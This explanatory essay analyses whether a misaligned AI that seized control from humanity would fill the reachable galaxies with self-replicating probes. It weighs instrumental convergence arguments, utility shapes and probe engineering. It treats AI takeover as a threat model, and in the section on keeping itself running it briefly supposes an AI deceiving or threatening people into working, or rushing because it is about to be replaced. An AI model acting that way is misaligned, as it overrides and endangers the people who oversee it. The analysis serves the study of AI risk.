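# Would a misaligned AI that took over fill the universe with AI systems, and who would "we" be in that history?

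## The claim and the steps needed to judge it

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. Many writers on the subject expect that the AI would then build industry on Earth and across the solar system. It would also send out spacecraft that copy themselves from whatever material they find, until its machines occupied other stars and eventually other galaxies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it very likely that a rogue superintelligence would have consequences beyond Earth in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others make much the same forecast but find it less bleak. They argue that a galaxy full of machines would still be part of the history that life on Earth began, and that humans would be to AI roughly what earlier life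 is to humans.

The claim is that if a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers and the rest of humanity would not endorse) takes control from humans, machines descended from it will eventually occupy most of the galaxies that anything leaving Earth can reach. This claim is conditional, so someone can accept it and still think a takeover very unlikely.

### Five links

Between taking over and filling the galaxies, a good deal has to go right for the AI. Each of these can fail while the others hold:

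1. **The AI keeps running without humans.** Chips wear out and power stations need repair. If the AI still depends on human engineers and then loses them, it stops when the electricity does.
2. **It has a goal that space can serve.** A system that wants as much of something as possible can always use another star. A system that wants one theorem proved may have no use for any.
3. **It can travel.** Its craft have to survive the journey, slow down at the far end and build something there.
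4. **Nobody stops it.** The obstacle might be surviving humans, a rival AI, or an older civilisation coming the other way.
5. **Its descendants persist.** The machines that arrive have to go on repairing and copying themselves for billions of years.

Some of these steps, such as the fourth, are easier to satisfy than they look. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson imagines a movement so opposed to cosmic expansion that it wants to prevent anyone from ever attempting it. Persuasion would not be enough, because opposition has to lapse only once, for long enough to let a single probe out. The movement's best option is to launch its own probes to occupy every world and do nothing there except keep others away. A rival AI would not prevent the outcome either, because if it won the race, the galaxies would still fill with AI systems.

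The fifth link is ambiguous. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that the values of a spreading civilisation might drift so far that one would be tempted to say it had been replaced rather than that it had survived. Such drift does not affect the claim that AI systems fill the reachable galaxies, since any machine descendant counts, but it matters a great deal for the stronger claim that the AI which took over gets what it wanted.

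Write T for the takeover and L1 to L5 for the links. The chance of a filled universe, given a takeover, is then

P(L1 | T) × P(L2 | T, L1) × P(L3 | T, L1, L2) × P(L4 | T, L1, L2, L3) × P(L5 | T, L1, L2, L3, L4)

where the bar means "given that". So the third factor is the chance that the AI can travel, given that it has taken over, runs without humans and has a use for space. It is not the chance that an AI picked at random could travel.

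When estimating the chance of a later step, it is easy to count earlier failures twice. Suppose a climber reaches the high camp on half of all attempts, and goes on to the summit on four out of five of those. The chance of reaching the summit is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Someone who judges the last stretch with all the failed attempts in mind might put it at 40% instead of 80%. Multiplying by a half again then gives 20%, because the failures below the camp have been counted twice. Anyone who estimates the AI's prospects of space travel by thinking about present-day rockets makes the same mistake, because an AI that already runs its own mines, foundries and power stations has much of what it needs to build probes.

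Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses this form of argument for an earlier stretch of the road, from today to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. The first three of Carlsmith's six premises have chances of 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. The full chain came to roughly 5%, and a year later Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith also lists the ways such a calculation can mislead, and all of them apply here. One is the climber's mistake, the failure to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. Another is that the answer depends on how finely one slices the argument. A cautious person who never goes above 90% for anything will arrive at 59% with five premises and 35% with ten, on the same evidence. (Using very few premises is no cure, since it can hide how many things have to go right.)

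The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. This matters for the second link, because several AI systems might share power after a takeover, most of them with no interest in growth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a fast industrial expansion would still happen if some of them wanted one, unless the rest coordinated or fought to prevent it. The links are therefore best read as claims about some AI at some time, not about the first AI on the day it wins.

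### Takeover without extinction

The word "misaligned" is narrower than "harmful". Carlsmith uses it only for unintended behaviour that is competent and results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money but buys the wrong shares is incompetent rather than misaligned. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the firm. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's future. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply.

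Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts a case as takeover only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. It excludes cases where the AIs acquire power through deals with humans that they largely honour, and futures where digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power. A takeover in this sense need not kill anyone. Redwood Research guesses that, given a takeover, literal human extinction is about 25% likely and the expected death toll is about half of the people then living.

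The guess rests mostly on how little the AI would give up by keeping humans alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very faint preference for human survival might be enough to outweigh that. A commenter on the post thinks such a preference is much less likely, at 10 to 15% at most, which would make extinction the usual result. Nobody has data on this, and the two views differ on how much concern for humans would remain in an AI whose training had gone badly wrong.

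The disagreement changes little for the claim about the galaxies, though. The AI could boil the oceans to cool its factories, keep a human population in a shelter, and still launch its probes at about the same time. Humans could also become a small minority without anyone dying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AIs that can copy themselves could become far more numerous than people.

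Humans could also go extinct without an AI takeover. If an engineered disease kills everyone while AI systems still rely on human-run power plants, those systems will lose power and nothing will leave Earth.

### Probes, horizons and the filter

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on self-reproducing machines was published in 1966, after his death. If each probe makes two copies and then stops, the thirty-seventh generation numbers about 137 billion, more than one for each of the roughly hundred billion stars in a galaxy like ours. Travel takes up most of the time. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) cites Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through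 the whole galaxy in as little as 650,000 years.

According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the probes need not be reliable, because the expansion continues as long as they replicate faster than they fail. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) distinguishes the indifferent spread of machines from a biological species gradually settling worlds that suit it. Kipping suspects that differences in habitability, which might leave large gaps in a biological settlement, would matter less to machines.

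The speed of light does constrain them, because nothing can travel through space faster. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so whoever launches a probe towards it must wait at least five million years for the probe to arrive and send back even one image.

The same limit, together with the expansion of space, determines the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that something leaving Earth now could ever get to. Ord calls this the affectable universe and gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light years and about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe. Telescopes can pick up light emitted long ago by a galaxy that is now 20 billion light years away, but a probe that left today at the speed of light would never get there, because the space in between grows too fast. "Filling the universe" can therefore only mean filling this region, or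 whatever part of it slower craft can reach.

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, but recent results make that assumption look less safe. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes results from a survey of millions of galaxies that suggest dark energy is not constant. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers the final results of a 20-year survey, which also do not quite fit the leading theory. If the acceleration dies away, the boundary moves.

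The Great Filter is whatever makes it very rare for lifeless matter to produce a civilisation that visibly spreads through space. The filter lies in Earth's past if the first living cell was extremely unlikely to form, or ahead of us if cells and clever animals are common but technological species nearly always destroy themselves. A researcher writing in The Conversation asks whether AI could be the filter.

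### What would happen, who "we" are, and whether it is bad

Arguments about this scenario tend to mix up three questions: what would happen, whether "we" would still be part of it, and whether it would be bad. Physics and evidence about AI systems help answer the first, but they don't determine who counts as "we" or what is worth caring about.

Suppose that a misaligned AI takes over, every human dies within a few years, and over the next million years its probes settle the Milky Way. Ana and Ben both accept this forecast. Ana thinks of the machines as descendants because they learned language, mathematics and history from human writing, so on her view "we" now live around a hundred billion stars. Since she also believes that the machines have lives worth living, she regards the deaths as a terrible crime at the start of a future that went fairly well. Ben uses "we" for human beings. He thinks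 our history ended when the last person died, and he finds little consolation in the settled galaxy. Because they already agree on the forecast, better estimates of probe speed would not resolve their disagreement.

Their answers about "we" don't determine their answers about value, either. Ana could keep calling the machines family and still judge the outcome a horror, as she might if a son murdered his relatives and inherited their house. Ben could believe that humanity is gone and still be glad that there are at least some beings enjoying their lives in the galaxy.

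Some writers agree that the machines would spread but disagree about how bad that would be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to spread, and address their warning to people who hope that the stars will one day be full of love and joy. Some advocates of faster AI development expect the same, and infer that replacement by AI would be much less bad for the far future than extinction with no AI successors. Carlsmith uses separate premises for whether AI systems disempower humanity and whether that would be an existential catastrophe, roughly the ruin of humanity's long-term prospects. He allows that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, but objects to forcing it on people who never chose it.

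### The order of the steps

The first step is to ask what the AI would want, because its range and speed matter only if it has a reason to leave. The second is to estimate that range and speed, because an empty night sky is surprising only if machines could have crossed it by now. The third is to consider the evidence of the night sky, and the last is to account for the fact that anyone who sees untouched stars lives somewhere that expanding machines haven't yet overrun. How much this weakens the evidence depends on which observers we count ourselves among.

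The contest between different kinds of machine comes next, because the candidates for "we" in the far future are the machines that still hold the territory then, and they may have little in common with the AI that left Earth. It is not much use asking whom "we" includes, and then what would be lost, until those candidates are identified. Leaving the question of value until last also keeps it from biasing judgments about whether machines will reach the stars, since people who hope for machine heirs and people who want to raise the alarm both have a motive to believe they will.

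## Test whether the AI's goals would lead it beyond Earth

An AI that has taken over and can run its own mines and factories will send out probes only if that helps it get something it wants. Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would want. People who expect it to expand usually argue that its exact goals make little difference, because matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

### Different goals, the same means

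Agents pursue final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else. Few people enjoy filing a tax return, for example, but nearly everyone has a reason to do it. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that most very capable AI systems would have reasons to protect themselves, to stop anyone from changing their goals and to acquire resources, whatever their designers built them for. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and expected them in any advanced system unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

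In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) divided the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

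Four steps lead from there to the galaxies:

1. With mature technology, an AI can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, defences, and whatever it values for its own sake.
2. Earth holds a vanishingly small share of the matter and energy within reach.
3. Once self-replicating probes are possible, the AI pays only for building and launching the first one.
4. At that price, even resources of marginal value are worth having.

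The resources needed in step 3 are small. A thousand-tonne probe contains less than a billionth of a billionth of Earth's mass. Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence to spread in all directions until the expansion of the universe put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

His argument requires the AI to have the technology, though, and it becomes much harder to assess if the AI has rivals of similar power. He also lists reasons why an AI might not develop a technology. The AI might have no use for the technology, be too impatient to invest in it, have a final value or binding commitment that rules it out, or fear what the technology would do if the AI's own control broke down.

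### A model of an agent that gathers resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to prove a version of the argument. They model the universe as separate regions, each in some state, and at every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. Actions can use up or produce resources, and some require particular resources. The model can represent space travel by letting the agent act in a distant region only after it has obtained and spent the resources that stand for a spacecraft.

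The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region,

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever strategy makes this sum largest. If Uᵢ is the same for every state, the agent is indifferent to region i.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a project a "cheap lunch" if it returns more resources than it uses, as solar panels do when they produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent finds a cheap lunch in a region it doesn't care about. If the project is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy involves gathering resources there. If those resources also allow a better outcome in a region the agent does care about, then every optimal strategy involves gathering them. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region it takes resources from, as long as it values the improvement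 elsewhere more than any possible difference in that region's own state.

The Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of digits, illustrates the model. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of four digits each. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, where all four digits start as 0, and doesn't care about the region next door. Using only its home digits, it can burn two and flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns the four digits next door instead, it can flip all four at home.

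The agent might also want to leave the neighbouring region untouched. If that wish is worth one point, the agent still burns the region, because burning it yields 4 points and staying out yields 2 + 1 = 3. If the wish is worth three points, the agent stays out, because that yields 2 + 3 = 5. In this model, an aversion to expansion can keep the agent from expanding, but only if it is worth more than the two points expansion would add.

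The proofs are easy, as the two authors say, and the open question is how well the assumptions fit. Resources go into a common pool, so energy gathered in one region is available everywhere else a step later, unless someone writes the resources used in transport into the rules. That is a fair approximation on Earth, but it fails between galaxies, since energy from a star in Andromeda can't run a factory in Ohio. The theorems therefore give an AI that is indifferent to other galaxies a reason to go there only if something it gains on the trip can help at home. The agent in the model also plans perfectly and cares only about the final state, so it never minds waiting.

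### What a second galaxy is worth

Suppose an AI already controls the Milky Way's hundred billion stars and is considering another galaxy of the same size. How much it would gain depends on the shape of its utility function. An open-ended goal is one that more resources can always serve a little better. A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy fully. Writing R for the number of stars the AI controls, here are four possibilities:

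| Utility function | Value of the first galaxy | Extra value of the second |
|---|---|---|
| R | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| R / (R + 1) | just under 1 | 5 trillionths |
| 1 − e^(−R) | just under 1 | a decimal that starts with some 43 billion zeros |
| R up to one star, then flat | 1 | 0 |

The two functions in the middle rise more and more slowly but never stop rising, so strictly speaking they are open-ended. But an AI with the one that levels off faster would give up the second galaxy to avoid almost any inconvenience, so its goal is satiable in practice.

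The paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal, wants as many paperclips as possible, so it has the linear function in the top row. A second galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. It would even bet its whole galaxy on a fair coin toss if winning left it with slightly more than two galaxies.

An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips, another of Bostrom's examples, has the flat function. One factory is enough to meet its goal, and a second galaxy wouldn't help, at least if the AI is sure that it has 32.

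Bostrom argues that even an AI that cares only about what happens on Earth would expand, because it could use the extra resources to compute better ways of arranging Earth and to build stronger defences around it. The computing argument looks weak at galactic distances, because an answer computed in Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth. The AI would do better to build its computers around nearby stars.

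Defence is a more promising reason to expand, because an outpost can stop an intruder far from Earth. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a hostile civilisation ever reaches Earth, and outposts would halve it. That reduction is worth one two-thousandth of everything the AI cares about, which is vastly more than the materials for a probe are worth. But the probes might become a threat themselves, because they will copy themselves for millions of years, far from supervision. If the AI thinks there is more than a one in two thousand chance that their descendants will come back as enemies, it is safer not to send them.

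The last case is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible within a hundred years. It may quickly strip the solar system for materials. But nothing it launches can travel more than a hundred light years before the deadline, so it has no use for other galaxies.

Impatience can have a similar effect without a deadline. Bostrom argues that discounting the future would not eventually stop an expansion, because it reduces the present cost of launching a probe far in the future along with the present value of what the probe will collect. He leaves aside a constant factor, which depends on travel time because the AI spends resources at launch and gains more only on arrival. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a 42-year trip to the nearest star preserves about two thirds of the value of what the probe collects. A 2.5-million-year trip to another galaxy divides that value by a number with nearly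 11,000 digits. Even if a galaxy were worth a hundred billion billion times the cost of a probe, the AI would need a discount rate below about 0.002% a year for the trip to be worthwhile. A mildly impatient AI might therefore settle the Milky Way one star at a time and stop at its edge.

### Mixed goals, doubt and fear of rivals

Real AI systems are unlikely to have a single, simple goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to expect expansion. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another supplement to their book, they compare a diver's need for oxygen with the wish to make the world better. A diver who is out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody keeps stockpiling oxygen canisters at home. The wish for a better world has no such limit. A person with both preferences can never be fully satisfied, and neither can an AI with thousands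 of preferences if even one of them has no limit.

The arithmetic supports them. Take the function that levels off at 1 and add a very small open-ended part:

U(R) = R / (R + 1) + aR

If a is one trillionth, a whole star adds a trillionth of a point through the open-ended part of the AI's goal. The second galaxy then adds a tenth of a point through that part, but only five trillionths through the main part, which the first galaxy had already satisfied almost completely. The open-ended part, though tiny, therefore accounts for about 20 billion times as much of the AI's interest in the second galaxy as the main part does.

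This calculation leaves out anything that might count against going. Carlsmith has a framework for an AI that is deciding whether to seize power, and it works just as well for one that is deciding whether to leave. Besides the prize, it takes account of how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do, and how content it is with its best alternative. Measured against staying at home, the AI should launch if

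p × G > (1 − p) × F + D

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from success, F the loss from failure and D the AI's dislike of expanding.

The 20 billion reachable galaxies hold roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars if each galaxy has a hundred billion. Let p be one half and F close to zero, since losing a probe barely matters to the AI. Let D be 0.01, so that the wish to stay local is worth 1% of the AI's satisfaction at home. If a is one trillionth, G is two billion and the AI launches. If a is 10⁻²⁴, G is 0.002 and the AI stays. The AI's choice changes when a is about 10⁻²³. Even an extremely faint open-ended preference can therefore outweigh the wish to stay local, though not an arbitrarily faint one, because the number of reachable stars is finite.

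A dislike that grows with each star is a different matter. Suppose the AI values untouched stars, and every star it occupies costs it an amount b. The open-ended part of its utility is now (a − b)R, and if b is larger than a, the AI has no wish to occupy any number of stars. Love of wilderness is as insatiable as love of paperclips, so the argument about mixtures can also favour restraint. (Even this AI might launch probes to keep others away, like the opponents of expansion whom Olson imagines.)

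An AI would also stay on Earth if its values flatly prohibited leaving. Carlsmith points out that an AI with many easy ways of taking over can usually find one that its values allow. For example, an AI that won't lie may be able to take over without lying. Having many options helps the AI less here, because every way of spreading through the universe requires leaving Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two further arguments that apply even to an AI whose goals are all modest. One is that the AI may never be certain it has succeeded. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep spending energy to make sure it was. Bostrom makes the same point about the 32 paperclips, which the AI could count again and again.

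Doubt about its count may give the AI little reason to expand beyond one galaxy. Suppose that with one star's worth of equipment it has a one in a million chance of having miscounted, and that this chance halves each time it doubles the resources it spends on checking. With a galaxy's worth the chance is 10⁻¹⁷, and a second galaxy's worth would only halve that. Even the slightest reason to stay at home would outweigh so small a gain. Bostrom allows for this, because his AI keeps testing only as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. More counting also may not help if the remaining doubt is about whether the AI's own memory is sound.

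Fear of rivals is a better reason for a modest AI to expand, because the risk from them may not be tiny. The AI may want to defend its red car until the end of time against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* lists a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed alongside maximisers of paperclips and diamonds. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with any open-ended preference would rather share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none. A coalition of AIs that had already divided the universe would have the same preference about newcomers. It is hard to say how much territory a cautious AI needs to be safe, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands the strategy involved.

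An AI designed to accept any plan that is good enough, instead of looking for the best one, could still cause expansion beyond Earth. It doesn't need another galaxy to reach its target, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that one sure way to reach it is to build a second, powerful AI that does maximise. Accepting any plan that is good enough doesn't give the first AI a reason to avoid this one.

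### From "could" to "would"

Even if an AI could fill the galaxies and would benefit from doing so, it doesn't follow that it will. Assuming that it does is the most common mistake in this area. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help with most people's goals, yet few people set out to become billionaires, because trying takes up one's life and usually fails. Similarly, if an AI's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

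Gallow then tests the convergence thesis by supposing that chance alone fixes an AI's desires and asking what it would probably choose. The AI turns out to be biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. For example, if it can take the one prize offered today or wait and choose from 99 others tomorrow, it takes today's only about one time in a hundred, because it will nearly always prefer one of the later prizes.

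Gallow shows that this is not a bias towards survival and growth. The same AI will often choose a round of Russian roulette over a safe option that leaves it no further choices, because surviving the round leads to another choice. Gallow also finds no general bias towards gathering resources. Because the bias is towards having further choices, it is unclear whether it would favour sending probes into space. Machines at a distant star can use it or leave it alone, so sending them keeps options open. But once self-replicating probes are on their way, it may be impossible to call them back.

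Critics reply that the model leaves out what makes resources useful. It assigns each complete history of the world a value unrelated to the value of any other, so a history in which the AI gathers energy and makes a million paperclips is no more likely to satisfy the AI than one in which it gathers nothing and makes none. Most goals that people can describe are more orderly than this. If an AI cares about how many paperclips exist and not how they were made, energy is useful to it across many histories. Gallow accepts that this is the right place to object, and asks which probability distribution over desires the critics would use instead. The dispute is therefore about what the goals of AI systems tend to look like, which decision theory can't settle.

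In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers everything another does and something more. It will almost certainly prefer the position if it extends the agent's reach in every direction.

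But most real choices involve giving something up, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with all but one of the outcomes prefers the first position, because ruling out the bad outcome makes it certain to be happy. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is making it.

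Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any maximiser would want. An AI that has already taken over Earth seems to fit. But power over other galaxies matters to it only if it cares, directly or indirectly, about what happens there. A goal picked at random from all possible goals will almost always place some value on events in distant galaxies, so a result about random goals largely leaves out AIs that care only about Earth and would stay here.

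Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is the most sceptical of the three, arguing that many agents may pursue power without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help most people, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that the AI's desire for power would outweigh all its other concerns, a condition Thorstad calls rapid swamping. In the formula above, this means a gain G so large that D makes no difference.

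Thorstad also criticises well-known theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which imply that an agent tends to avoid being switched off because a running machine has more options than a stopped one. He imagines that the agent can permanently enter a place called Dreamland, which contains a huge number of harmless states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most agents will go in and stay. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike, but would then have to give up the method of counting options. Similarly, an AI might find as many options in a simulated world as in other galaxies, and counting alone would then give it no reason to prefer the galaxies.

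Some of Thorstad's objections are mainly reasons to doubt that an AI would overthrow humanity at all, so they have less force against the claim about the galaxies, which assumes a takeover. An AI that has taken over has already shown that scruples won't always stop it. Much of what keeps people from robbing banks, such as concern for victims and fear of arrest, would also be absent in an empty galaxy.

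### Planet-sized goals

One likely source of misaligned goals is a failed attempt to build something useful. Developers who worry about accidents would probably give their prototypes tasks limited to one planet, to contain the damage and make the system easier to understand. A military would have no reason to build a weapon with goals involving other stars. So perhaps most AIs that go wrong would ruin Earth and never leave the solar system.

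A goal limited to one place can still require unlimited resources, for example if the AI wants as much gold as possible in one particular valley. But this would explain expansion only as far as the nearest useful supplies. It is hard to think of a task on Earth that would justify waiting hundreds of thousands of years for material from across the galaxy. Even defence might not require distant expansion, since an AI that feared faraway enemies could keep quiet and build a shell around the Sun to hide its light.

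A stronger reply is that developers no longer write down an AI's goals, but train the system and hope it learns the goals they had in mind. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Nothing in its training taught it that a certain number of keys was enough. Likewise, an AI trained entirely on Earth never meets a case where getting as much as possible on Earth differs from getting as much as possible anywhere, so its training doesn't determine which goal it learns. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI whose idea of harmlessness includes preventing harm in the distant future, which its designers never intended.

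Another objection starts from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, it could also love unspoiled nature, want to use as little as possible, or insist on staying in the solar system. Developers might even choose such goals. This is a good answer to the claim that expansion is inevitable, but it shows only that restraint is possible, not that it is more likely than expansion. Tarsney notes that someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

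It would be just as wrong to assume that every misaligned AI is a maximiser. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited time, since much of the work people want from them is over quickly. Some misaligned AIs may want things that cost very little to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving them those things, but warns that an AI that also wants to disempower its developers could then concentrate on that.

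The share of misaligned AIs with open-ended goals could be quite low, but it is probably higher among those that take over. Carlsmith notes that an AI has reason to seize power only if it cares about results over a period long enough to gain that power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no such reason. Suppose that one misaligned AI in five has an open-ended goal with no deadline, and that these AIs take over 10% of the time, while the rest do so 1% of the time. Out of a thousand misaligned AIs, 20 with open-ended goals and 8 others would take over, so about 71% of takeovers would be by AIs whose goals give them a use for another galaxy.

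The share of takeovers by AIs with open-ended goals depends heavily on how often modest AIs take over. An AI with a small, local goal may still seize power so that nobody can switch it off before it finishes. If modest AIs took over 5% of the time instead of 1%, they would account for 40 takeovers and open-ended AIs for 20, so the open-ended share would fall to a third.

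## Calculate how far and how fast machines could spread

An AI with a use for other stars still has to keep itself running on Earth. It needs the people who make its chips and run its power stations until it has machines to do their work.

A small difference in how fast robots build replacements can determine whether their numbers grow or shrink. Suppose the AI has a thousand robots, and a fifth of them wear out every year. If the robots build 150 replacements in the first year and keep building at the same rate per robot, the workforce shrinks by 5% a year and halves about every fourteen years. If they build 250, it doubles about every fourteen years.

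An AI clever enough to defeat humanity would probably foresee this problem. It could wait, or it could pay, deceive or threaten people into working until its robots could replace them. The threshold is a more serious obstacle for an AI that acts in a hurry, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it, or for one whose takeover involves a war that destroys the chip factories.

To pass the threshold, the AI needs robots that can build their whole supply chain as well as more robots. Robots need motors, motors need copper wire and magnets, and those need mines and smelters, which wear out too. Engineers say a system has closure if it can make everything it needs to copy itself. Coming close is not enough, because growth stops when the parts it can't make run out. Suppose a 20-tonne factory can make 99% of its own mass and has to import the rest as computer chips. Each copy needs 200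 kilograms of chips, so a stock of 20 tonnes is enough for only a hundred copies, however much ore is left.

On Earth, the AI would inherit working mines, smelters and chip plants, so it would mainly have to staff and maintain them. A probe has to carry the means to rebuild that whole supply chain from rock.

### What self-copying machines can do so far

Nobody has built a machine that digs up rock and turns it into a copy of itself, but designs exist for parts of the job. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a "Builder" that takes in a stream of blocks, pushes them into rows, glues the rows into a sheet and lifts the sheet out of the way. It can assemble another Builder, or a larger one. But the design covers only assembly. The blocks, including those that do the pushing and gluing, arrive ready-made and in the right order.

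According to *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022), newer techniques such as 3D printing in metal have made self-replication with "vitamins" more realistic than ever. Vitamins are parts that a machine can't make and has to get from outside, like the chips in the example above. Relying on them may be acceptable on the Moon, where Earth can send more, but Earth can't resupply a probe in another galaxy.

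Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tries to do without them. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, he sketches a lunar industry that uses the simplest technology that will work, because every exotic material needs its own mine and chemistry. Wiring, mirrors and structures are made of aluminium from common highland rock. Iron and titanium come from the dark plains, and nickel and cobalt from meteorites. Porcelain insulates the cables instead of plastic. A fully grown factory module weighs 20 tonnes and needs 2 megawatts, roughly what a hundred-metre square of solar panels produces in full sunlight. Ellery prefers nuclear reactors, which also work through the lunar night, and chooses an old type that runs on unenriched uranium.

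Ellery lists the chemical reactions step by step and recycles most of the reagents, which makes closure look possible in principle. This doesn't show that machines could run all these processes together, repair one another and produce more than they consume. His low-tech approach is also in tension with his view that a replicating probe needs a capable AI to run it, because advanced chips are among the hardest things to make. He answers that a simple replicator can build more complex machines later, since it can construct anything for which it has instructions and materials. Until then, the probe would have to rely on the chips it brought.

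Small errors might also build up from copy to copy. Ellery proposes protecting the instructions with error-correcting codes and the parts with precise measurement and calibration. Both are standard in computing and manufacturing, but nobody has tried them on a machine whose measuring tools are copies of copies.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) made the best-known calculation of what closure would make possible. They asked whether humans or aliens could send probes to every galaxy within reach, assuming that engineers can eventually copy anything found in nature and that any task that can be performed can be automated. An AI that runs its own industry has already gone a long way towards satisfying the second assumption.

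Armstrong and Sandberg propose powering the launches by turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors. They start with one square kilometre of panels on the surface. The panels run machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors and generators that send more power back to the diggers. They assume that a third of the sunlight ends up as useful power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, half the material is usable, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

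On those figures, a square kilometre of collectors lifts about a million tonnes of rock a year, enough to make about 130 square kilometres of new collectors. The new collectors do the same five years later. Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

The growth is so fast that the exact assumptions hardly matter. If the collectors were a hundred times less productive, each square kilometre would yield only 1.3 more a year. With the same five-year delay, the swarm would still grow by about a third every year and be complete in roughly 130 years. But if the machines can't make some vital part from what they find on Mercury, and can't get it elsewhere, the swarm will stop growing when their stock runs out.

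### Launching and stopping

The part of the probe that lands and copies itself, which Armstrong and Sandberg call the replicator, weighs 30 grams in their main design. They support this low figure by pointing out that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. The information the replicator needs would weigh a few grams at most if stored as densely as in DNA. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself.

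Magnetic launchers or lasers near the Sun would bring the probes up to speed. Stopping is harder, because the probe has to carry its own fuel, and braking the fuel takes more fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed:

Δv = c × tanh(k × ln(m₀ / m₁))

Here c is the speed of light, m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass after braking, and k measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. For nuclear fission, k is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, a fission probe must be about a million times heavier before braking than after, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe. An antimatter rocket, with k at 0.57, could stop the same replicator from that speed with a total mass of 79 grams. Stopping it from 99% of light speed by fission would take a probe heavier than Jupiter.

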